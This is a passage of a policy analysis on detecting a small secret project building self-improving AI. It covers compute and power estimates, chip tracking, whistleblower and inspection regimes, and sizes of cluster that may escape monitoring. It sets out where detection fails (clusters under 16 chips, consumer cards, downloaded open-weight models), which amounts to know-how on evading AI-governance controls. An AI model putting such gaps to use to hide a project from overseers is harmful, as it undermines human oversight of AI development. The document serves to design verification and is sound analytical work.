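They rate computing power high on all four. None of the other inputs they compare (data, algorithms and skilled people) gets a high rating on any of them.

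Their case is about industrial-scale computing, and they advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. Detectability is the property most reduced when the facility is small. The facilities they describe hold tens of thousands of chips and cover up to several football fields. Building one can cost billions of dollars and requires permits and an allocation of power. One of their examples, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A one-megawatt building could be small enough not to attract attention.

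Epoch AI's database gives some idea of how much a search through public sources misses. It lists 96 sites with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, an average of 157 megawatts each. It usually includes only sites that will have at least about 100 megawatts when complete, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Presumably most of the missing capacity belongs to ordinary companies that aren't hiding anything. A utility or a police force has records that Epoch AI lacks, but it couldn't use the size of the building to decide where to look.

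If a search found a facility, someone would still have to identify the models inside it, and Sastry and colleagues note that most data centres also run work unrelated to AI.

Excludability depends on who controls the chips, so in principle it works at any scale. A cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, can cut off a customer with 100 chips as easily as one with 100,000. A group that owns its machines is harder to stop, because the seller can no longer refuse the sale. Sastry and colleagues would also exempt consumer hardware as far as possible. They admit that this could leave a gap, since gaming cards can in principle train models, though less efficiently.

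Chips are easier to count in a small building than in a large one, but an inspector has to get inside first. Even a correct count might not reveal anything the owner had to report. In 2023 a US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training most models. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a customer would have to pay a cloud company at least $100 million for that much computing, and they approved of a threshold that only large companies would reach. Byrnes guessed that training a brain-like AI would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the threshold.

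The concentration of suppliers is the property that applies best to a small buyer, whose data-centre chips come from the same few companies as Amazon's or Microsoft's. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia designed more than 90% of the GPUs for data centres, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print their finest patterns. However, 1,000 H100-equivalents are less than a thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2 alone. They would not stand out in a manufacturer's sales totals, so anyone using supplier concentration to find a small group would have to follow individual orders.

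### What a follower would need

The weak step in the industrial view is inferring what anyone would need from what the leading companies use. Those companies are competing to have the best system at any given time, and they also serve millions of customers. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that inference made up 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and 90% of the machine learning work at Amazon's cloud business. Epoch AI also cautions that one site may run many jobs for different users. The size of New Carlisle therefore doesn't show how much computing any single project there required.

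A later group would only have to build a self-improving AI, not beat the leaders. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute capability. The computation needed to build the best model in the world has been rising, while the computation needed to match any given older model falls every year as algorithms improve. If self-improvement begins at some fixed level of ability, the smallest facility that can reach it will shrink, even while the largest facilities keep growing.

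In mid-2024 the leading data centres had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A group trying to match one of those sites would need at most that many, and probably fewer with better methods. But 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the computing needed would have to fall by a factor of about 100 for a one-megawatt building to do the same work in the same time.

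People who hold the industrial view can fairly answer that the leading companies have a strong incentive to save money and could test any promising thousand-chip method on a small part of one site. If a method that cheap were known and good enough for self-improvement, they would probably be using it already. This is a good reason to doubt that a small group will develop self-improving AI first, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one could do it a few years later by copying what worked.

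Hanson's own reasoning makes copying more plausible. In 2008 he listed leaks of information among the things that stop one competitor from getting far ahead. A secret group benefits from those leaks too, because it can read what everyone else publishes while publishing nothing. It would still have far less computing power than the leaders, who would by then have had the same abilities for some time. That might limit the damage the group could do, but it wouldn't make the building easier to find. Sastry and colleagues expect that many AI capabilities, including risky ones, will eventually run on hardware that nobody can govern. They advise using the large, governable machines to develop defences before that happens.

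## The view that chips and people give a project away first

A group that wants 1,000 AI chips has to get them from somebody, and it needs people to install and run them. Several authors who write about verifying AI agreements think the chips and the people are better leads than an electricity bill. They would track the chips from the factory to the room where they run, and make it safe and worthwhile for anyone involved to report a secret project. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, where Yudkowsky also works, helped write three of the main works that take this view, so the agreement among those works is weaker evidence than it looks.

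### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips partly because they doubt that anyone could reliably find the buildings. They point out that a 5,000-chip site draws little power and that AI chips don't look very different from other computer equipment. Some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, which might be recognisable, but others are air-cooled.

Searching for data centres would also turn up mostly sites that don't do AI work. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the world has about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, and that more than 80% of data-centre electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. Inspectors would have to visit hundreds of sites, including some that run governments' classified networks, to find out which ones contained AI chips. If inspectors tracked the chips, they could skip most of those sites.

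To track chips, inspectors first establish where they are by checking owners' declarations and counting the chips. They then make sure the chips stay there, for example with security cameras. A chip could also report its own location by answering messages from servers in known places, since a quick reply means it must be nearby. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before anyone could trust those reports.

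New chips are easiest to track at the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory these chips need, and that TSMC dominates the step that joins the memory to the processor. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until someone installs it. If they did this for every new chip, anyone searching for hidden facilities would only have to account for chips sold earlier.

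These bottlenecks constrain a private group more than a state. China already has a growing chip industry, whereas a few people could not build a chip factory and would have to buy, rent or steal chips. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a project that needs only a few chips can more easily divert them from a tracked supply.

### What an ownership count can show

Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch AI count of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (78%) to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

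The remaining 4.5 million chips should not all be counted as hidden, because Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest secret cluster. A cluster of that size would rival the largest AI data centres in operation, so the limit rules out very little. It also does not rule out smaller clusters, since a million chips could fill a thousand buildings with 1,000 chips each.

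Tracing a chip to its owner does not reveal where the chip is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the chips. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 46%, measured by computing capacity. A cloud company may also rent its chips to a customer who is not listed in any count of chip owners, though the company would have its own records of that customer.

The count is far too coarse to find a small private group, so a searcher would need the sellers' records of individual orders. These usually give the buyer's name, while a utility's records give an address, so the two could be more useful together than either alone.

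### Why monitoring would begin at 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest limit on undeclared AI chips among the main proposals. The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work towards superintelligence, and anyone with AI chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a declared facility, open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s fill two of NVIDIA's standard eight-chip servers, which together draw roughly 16 to 21 kilowatts. The limit also applies to the chips' total memory, and chips that work together over fast connections count as one cluster.

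The number follows partly from the draft's limits on training. A training run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and one above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so:

10^22 FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Performing 10^24 FLOP would take 100 times as long, about two years. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the lower limit in a week, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

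Scher and colleagues also wanted a limit that would not affect ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Their last reason is that smaller clusters are harder to find. They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may be quite difficult below 100. They think a limit of 16 would be challenging to enforce, but say it might have to fall to eight.

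The small projects described earlier fall on both sides of this limit. Cannell's estimate of around 1,000 GPUs is well above it, and Byrnes's ten H100s are below it. Byrnes guesses that training would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, twice the amount that would require approval, so his project would break the training rule without triggering the hardware rule, and inspectors would have no routine way to notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone found a method that needed far fewer chips, the agreement would probably have to change and could become much harder to enforce.

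### Who might talk

People could reveal a project that chip records miss. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues rely on how hard it is to keep a large group quiet. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. The lists probably omit many others who would know something, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

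They propose three ways of learning from such people:

- Whistleblower programmes would let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer had told the verifier. Employees would meet the verifier regularly in person, and could report a false claim anonymously or for a reward.
- Interviews could expose people who have no wish to reveal anything but fail to keep their stories consistent.
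- Intelligence agencies could recruit informants or intercept communications without the operator's cooperation.

These measures need no new technology, so a government could begin quickly. They would also support the technical checks, because tampering with monitoring equipment requires people who might report it. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well the measures would work, since that depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are.

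Proponents of this view expect less from supplier records and inspections, which they treat as supplements because a determined operator could get around them. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records might point to a hidden one, and an audit might find financial discrepancies. An operator who tries to avoid these checks may have to involve more contractors, any of whom could reveal the project. Inspectors can confirm what is in a building, but they first need a reason to suspect that building.

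*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) extends the approach from chips to research. It assumes an agreement that bans some AI research, and it lists 28 ways to check compliance. Eight concern secret projects, and Scher informally ranks whistleblowers first. The whistleblower proposal follows the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer asylum to informants and their families.

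The next methods are intelligence work on known suspects and searches for unknown ones. Payments for rented chips or a run of hiring might give a known suspect away. Unknown groups are harder to find, because AI research needs no sizeable physical inputs except chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. Some groups might still reveal themselves by publishing their results or organising events.

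Scher then lists interviews and search warrants. Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search of their files could produce good evidence. The last three measures are lie detectors, sting operations aimed at people willing to join a secret project or supply it with chips, and public orders from national leaders against taking part in one. Scher notes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable, and suggests treating a result, even a weak one, only as a reason to investigate further.

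The pool of likely recruits may be small enough to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. If several such people left their jobs together and announced nothing, former colleagues would probably wonder why. These figures are much less helpful if Byrnes is right that the important work will come from people the leading companies ignore. By Scher and colleagues' higher estimate, tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

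Small-scale research is also hard to detect. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that developers used less computing capacity than eight H100s to produce about half of the improvements in method behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher calls that amount of capacity "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group would eventually need a bigger test. If it rented a monitored cluster, inspectors who reviewed the training code might notice an unpublished method.

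### When the group is small

Scher and colleagues also rate how useful each method would be to a government looking for clusters inside its own borders, a situation closer to the case of a private group. The table gives their ratings for the methods that follow chips or people. "Somewhat useful" means the government could not rely on the method.

| Method | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents |
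|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | very useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful |
| Interviews and informants | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful |
| Whistleblower programmes | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |
| Watching the black market | somewhat useful | very useful | very useful |
| Sting operations | no rating | very useful | very useful |

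The ratings are untested judgements by Scher and colleagues, but they support the preference for chips and people over electricity, since Scher and colleagues see no use for power monitoring at any of these three sizes. Scher and colleagues would allow a government 10 days to register clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for those above 16.

That timetable assumes a law requiring every owner to report. Without one, most of these methods are much less effective. An employee may have no offence to report, and a seller has less reason to ask what a customer wants the chips for, but a utility still meters a building's electricity whether or not the work inside is legal.

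A small group also has fewer people who could talk. If each participant had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 300 people would have about a 95% chance of at least one report that year, and a project with ten people about 10%. The real chance per person is unknown, and a small group can choose only the most loyal people, so the difference could be larger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, covers activities that use thousands of chips for months. It says that methods based on staff are unlikely to be robust for small-scale use of an AI model, because so few people are needed.

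A self-improving AI does the work of researchers who might otherwise have reported it, so a more successful project has fewer potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues answer that some people would remain, including the project's leaders and those who build and maintain the facility. They also suggest that developers could train the AI engineers themselves to refuse prohibited work and report it. Anyone who removed that training could become a witness too. Scher is less hopeful about the later stages, when AI systems can do the research and a project needs only computing. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verification.

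Outsiders may still notice a project with 1,000 chips, because its building needs electricians and cooling technicians. At the 2025 price, the chips alone would cost about $31 million, and a seller would probably remember a new customer who placed an order that large. An order for 16 chips is less memorable, since a university department or start-up might place the same one. Searching sales records would therefore also produce false alarms. If all 3.36 million chips with smaller or unknown owners were in clusters of 1,000, investigators would have 3,360 clusters to check, nearly all of them presumably innocent.

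Gaming cards are an even larger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. Scher and colleagues' definition could include them if someone gathered enough computing capacity in one place, but their draft has no system for registering individual cards. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to pool large numbers of consumer chips. This is reasonable for a project that involves thousands of owners, but less convincing for one group that buys its own cards, and it does not apply to Byrnes's single gaming PC.

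Chips that people already own are a problem for the whole approach. Scher and colleagues would ask manufacturers and distributors for several years of sales records, pay owners to hand over their chips or move them to monitored sites, and watch the repair trade and the black market. They estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once governments catalogue the larger clusters, so the draft asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor later sales and detect new clusters. But a few hundred missing chips, which would matter little in a contest between states, could be enough for a private group.

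Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that control of new chips can still work when the amount of computing that matters is small, but that finding hidden chips is the first part of the system to fail. The problem of hidden chips eases a little with time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and the untracked ones will gradually wear out or fall behind. But Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do in two years' time what takes 144 today. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. They warn that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

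## How much computing self-improvement would need

Byrnes expects ten chips to be enough, while people who hold the industrial view expect a serious project to fill a large data centre. Nobody can settle this by measurement because nobody has built a self-improving AI. The closest evidence is how much computing companies use to train their current models, which already do part of the work of AI research, and how well those models do when given a whole research project.

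### What current models took to train

AI companies usually keep their training totals secret, but Anthropic recently published an upper limit. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outsiders had typically guessed too high.

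The total covers both main stages of training, pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed the limit includes reinforcement learning.

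The best models may have needed more. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods could produce an equally good model with about 10^26. So 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable round figure for a model near the state of the art, though many Claude models took considerably less.

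Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to algorithmic progress, but still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims can both be true because better methods reduce the computing each training run needs, but researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce those methods.

These totals complicate regulating AI by the size of the training run. McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The commenter backslashN worries that the totals also weaken treaty proposals that rely on monitoring large clusters, and another commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than the planners had assumed.

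### From FLOP to megawatts

A training total becomes an electrical load once we know how fast the chips run and how long the run lasts. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a realistic average is about 40% of that speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip does:

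10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP per year

At this rate, 10^26 operations would take about 8,000 chips running for a year. Each chip draws 1 to 1.3 kilowatts, so together they would draw 8 to 10 megawatts. The smaller totals need proportionally fewer chips and less power. Finishing in three months instead of a year takes four times as many chips.

| Training total | H100s for a one-year run | Load for a one-year run | Load for a three-month run |
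|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 8,000 | 8–10 MW | 32–42 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 800 | 0.8–1 MW | 3–4 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 80 | 80–100 kW | 320–420 kW |

Companies usually aim to finish training sooner than in the one-year column. Nesov's revised guess is that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. At the speed above, that many chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in just under four months, drawing 25 to 33 megawatts.

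The loads in the table could be wrong by about a factor of two in either direction. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers use for part of their training, and newer chips do more work per watt. But a converted building with inefficient cooling would draw more power, and a small team would probably get less than 40% of peak performance from its chips at first.

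### How quickly the requirement falls

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

Measuring this is difficult because benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, stop being useful within months or a few years, once the best models get nearly everything right. An old model and a new one therefore often have no useful test in common. Ho and colleagues built a statistical model that puts the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many AI models on a single scale. Two AI models tested on different benchmarks can be linked through a third tested on both. The scale can then be used to estimate how much less computation a later model needed to reach the level of an earlier one.

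Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Scher and colleagues, for example, assumed a threefold gain each year. Any such estimate also depends on how much computation each model took, which outsiders often have to guess. If they overestimated every model by the same factor, the yearly rate would not change. If they overestimated recent models more than old ones, which Kaplan's disclosure makes plausible, methods have improved faster than estimated.

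With threefold yearly efficiency gains, a job that takes 10 megawatts today would take 10 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 megawatts in two years. With sixfold gains, it would take 10 ÷ 6² ≈ 0.28 megawatts, and the gap widens each year. The table assumes a run of the same length on the same kind of chip.

| Years from now | Load if methods improve threefold a year | Load if methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
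| 0 | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 MW | 1.7 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 MW | 0.28 MW |
| 3 | 370 kW | 46 kW |

At the faster rate, the electrical load needed to match a 2026 model would fall in two years from that of a university campus to that of two or three grocery stores. Buying newer chips at the end of that period would halve the remaining load.

Fast progress in methods also limits how far a group can reduce its load by training slowly. Developers largely settle on a method when a run begins, so a long run finishes with an old method. Suppose methods improve by a factor g each year and the group wants the best model it can have on a fixed date. A run of L years does computation in proportion to L, but its method is L years old by the end, so each FLOP contributes only g^(−L) as much as it would with the latest method. The product, L × g^(−L), is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln g, which is about seven months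 if methods improve sixfold a year and eleven months if they improve threefold. A year is therefore near the upper end of sensible run lengths for a group that can keep up with new methods, and the one-year loads above are low estimates for such a group.

### Why a small team might miss the gains

The sixfold figure describes a whole industry, in which thousands of researchers test ideas on very large clusters. A few people working in secret would not make discoveries nearly as fast. They would have to copy the industry's discoveries, and companies don't publish everything. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, so some of what Anthropic knows has presumably not spread even to other large companies.

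China's AI companies give some idea of how much copying helps. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are about six to seven months behind the American leaders, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Following closely includes training on American models' answers, adopting proven methods, and hearing other researchers' ideas. If the computation needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, losing seven months means needing almost three times as much. A secret group could still use published papers and downloadable models, but it would hear less from other researchers and start with far fewer people than a Chinese AI company.

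Some improvements also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design might save only about a tenth of the computation in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A group training at 10^24 FLOP would then gain less from the same published method than the industry trend suggests. Davidson thinks the effect barely matters for leading companies, because they probably remeasure their progress every few months as their runs grow. A small group's runs may not grow, so this reasoning applies less well to it.

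The requirement would still fall for a small team, because I/O savings, better data and more efficient designs eventually become public. But a searcher who assumes the full sixfold reduction every year is assuming the best case for the group.

### What the final run leaves out

The computing reported for training a model excludes the experiments that led to it, which can take far more computing than the final run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that the data centres OpenAI uses had about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 1.7 million H100 chips. The 8,000 chips that could train a 10^26-operation model in a year are about 0.5% of that. Much of the remainder serves customers, so the comparison exaggerates what research needs, but no leading company has progressed with only enough chips for one final run.

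History also suggests that experiments matter. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that researchers had many of the basic ideas of AI in the 1950s and 1960s but lacked the resources to carry them out. Faster research may even increase demand for chips. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026. OpenAI said that the rise coincided with greater use of its coding agents and more available computing, and that computing could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

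Anthropic's totals include reinforcement learning, which an estimate based only on pretraining would miss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A group that started with somebody else's pretrained model could therefore still improve it considerably.

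A self-improving AI also needs computing power to do its research, probably running as many copies at once. Anthropic monitored more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working simultaneously on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000.

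Those prices give a rough ceiling on the electricity. At the earlier figure of $38 million for a facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents, each one costs about $38,000, or $26 a day over four years. If the whole $2,400 a day went to hardware, it would pay for about 90 H100-equivalents, which draw 90 to 120 kilowatts. The price also has to cover profit and the cost of developing the model, so the actual load is probably several times lower. Ten researchers using agents at the median rate would need up to about a megawatt, as much power as a one-year training run of 10^25 FLOP.

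### Can AI do the research yet?

These estimates all assume that a model of some size can do AI research with little human help. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in 2026 by asking AI agents to write whole research papers, and the agents did badly.

The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent that could not see the paper's findings. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate check on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra credit for renting GPUs, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

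The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, set up the GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments. They were much worse at choosing which hypothesis to pursue and recognising when an approach had failed. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly carried on regardless. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000, and one declared its project finished seven hours early. More computing of the same kind would probably not have helped them much, because their main weakness was judgement.

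Kirgis and colleagues, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describe their finding as early evidence from two case studies. They also note that agents make progress on AI research tasks when success is easy to check.

An Anthropic experiment from August shows how little hardware such a task can take. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to correct one kind of bad behaviour in another model. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on a single H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. It then kept what worked and tried again. The agents improved the model on all ten benchmarks, and within six hours on average, their best methods beat those proposed by experienced researchers.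 Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

A single H200 uses too little electricity for any search of electricity records to find it. But the agents had a score to improve, and people had chosen the benchmarks and decided what counted as success. The agents were also using a model that somebody else had already trained. At the same price, running 30,000 such agents around the clock would cost about a billion dollars a year.

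AI agents do a growing share of ordinary research work inside the leading companies. OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35% of those that involved launching one. Infobae reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development and takes part in more than 90%.

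METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates that AI abilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic has thousands of agents and a great many chips, so the estimate doesn't show what the same model could do for ten people with a megawatt of power.

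Nobody knows whether the acceleration could continue without more and more chips. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, calculates that the feedback from AI into better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think both sides rely on shakier data than most people realise and want experiments to settle the question. If progress does depend on ever larger experiments, a small facility would run out of computing power at a point where a large one could continue.

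### The head start from downloadable models

A small group doesn't have to train its first model, because several companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag by finding when a model available only from its developer first reached each one's score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports larger gaps for Chinese models, of six to seven months, and perhaps as many as nine if American companies get better at preventing others from training on their models' answers. Companies also have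 stronger models that they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the state of the art than these figures show.

Downloading a model saves the group the largest single piece of computing in the project. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 55 billion for each token, a word or piece of a word. Stored at one byte per parameter, it would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, which draw about 16 to 21 kilowatts. Training takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter for each token, so training Ergo further on a trillion tokens would take:

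6 × 5.5 × 10^10 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP

About 26 H100s could train the model on a trillion more tokens in a year, drawing 26 to 34 kilowatts. That is one three-hundredth of the load for a 10^26-operation training run. The extra training might not make the model a better researcher, however.

The head start may be less useful today than the short delay suggests. Ergo scores about as well as Claude Fable 5 on an index of tests, but a good score doesn't show that a model can choose its own research directions. A group that downloads Ergo gets a model that is good at programming and assisting with research, but its own people would probably still have to decide what to try. That could change soon, because if the delay stays between three and nine months, models as good as today's best public ones will be available to download during 2027.

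### Which sizes are plausible

The table gives the loads under different assumptions about what a group has to do. Where the group trains a model from scratch, the upper figures are three times the load of the final training run, a guess meant to leave room for experiments and agents.

| What the group does | Approximate load | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Improves a downloaded model, with up to ten researchers and their agents | 50 kW to 1 MW | open-weight models become good enough to do most of the research |
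| Trains a match for a 2026 Claude model in two years' time | 0.3 to 3 MW | methods keep improving three- to sixfold a year, and the group can copy them |
| Trains a match for a 2026 Claude model now | 8 to 30 MW | the group knows Anthropic's methods |
| Keeps up with the leading companies | hundreds of megawatts or more | the group has billions of dollars |

A private group could hardly afford the last of these, and the smallest version of the third would cost about $300 million. The first is the most worrying for a searcher because it needs the least power and is already partly possible. But it depends on an AI that can choose its own research directions, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at that. Only an undiscovered method like the one Byrnes expects would bring the load far below 50 kilowatts.

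For the next few years, someone searching for a small private project should mainly expect loads between about 50 kilowatts and 3 megawatts. Over most of that range, the facility would use more electricity than a grocery store but less than a large hospital.

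## Whether such a facility stands out among ordinary electricity users

A hidden facility that draws between 50 kilowatts and 3 megawatts would appear in a utility's records as one business customer among many. Whether a searcher could pick it out depends on what data the utility collects and how many other customers have similar data.

### What a utility records

A utility usually first learns of a facility when the owner asks for a connection and states how much power the site will need. Very large requests now get close attention. By late July 2026, large customers had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and roughly 90% of the requests came from data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). The governor paused approvals for new large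 data centres and ordered an audit of 247 projects with requests of at least 75 megawatts and 214 with requests between 25 and 75.

A 3-megawatt project would fall far below the audit's lower limit and most of the other new limits. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, reports that FERC, the US energy regulator, has approved a rule for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC. Utilities there must report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads. That much power would run roughly 38,000 to 50,000 H100s. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes new procedures that six regional grid operators have proposed for large customers. All of these rules are meant to protect the grid and other customers' bills. Someone who wants as much power as a shopping mall can probably apply for it like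 any other business.

Once a customer is connected, the utility has its meter readings. An interval meter records how much electricity the customer uses in each block of minutes. Dividing that amount by the length of the block gives the average load, and the highest of these averages is the customer's peak. The readings can show when a shop opens and closes, but not changes within a block. AI training makes the load rise and fall once a second, so if a block lasted 15 minutes, it would average about 900 of these swings and the record would look flat.

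Engineers summarise how steady a customer is with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A customer who draws the same power all the time has a load factor of 1. For homes, the figure is about 0.3. ERCOT says a megawatt can power about 250 Texas homes on a hot summer day or a cold winter night, which is 4 kilowatts each, while the average American home draws 1.2 kilowatts over the year. The true load factor for Texas homes is probably a little higher, because air conditioning there also raises the yearly average.

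A busy AI server's load is much steadier. In the measurements described earlier, an eight-H100 server drew about 7.8 kilowatts on average during demanding training and 8.4 kilowatts at its peak, a load factor of about 0.93. Idle time between training runs would lower the load factor.

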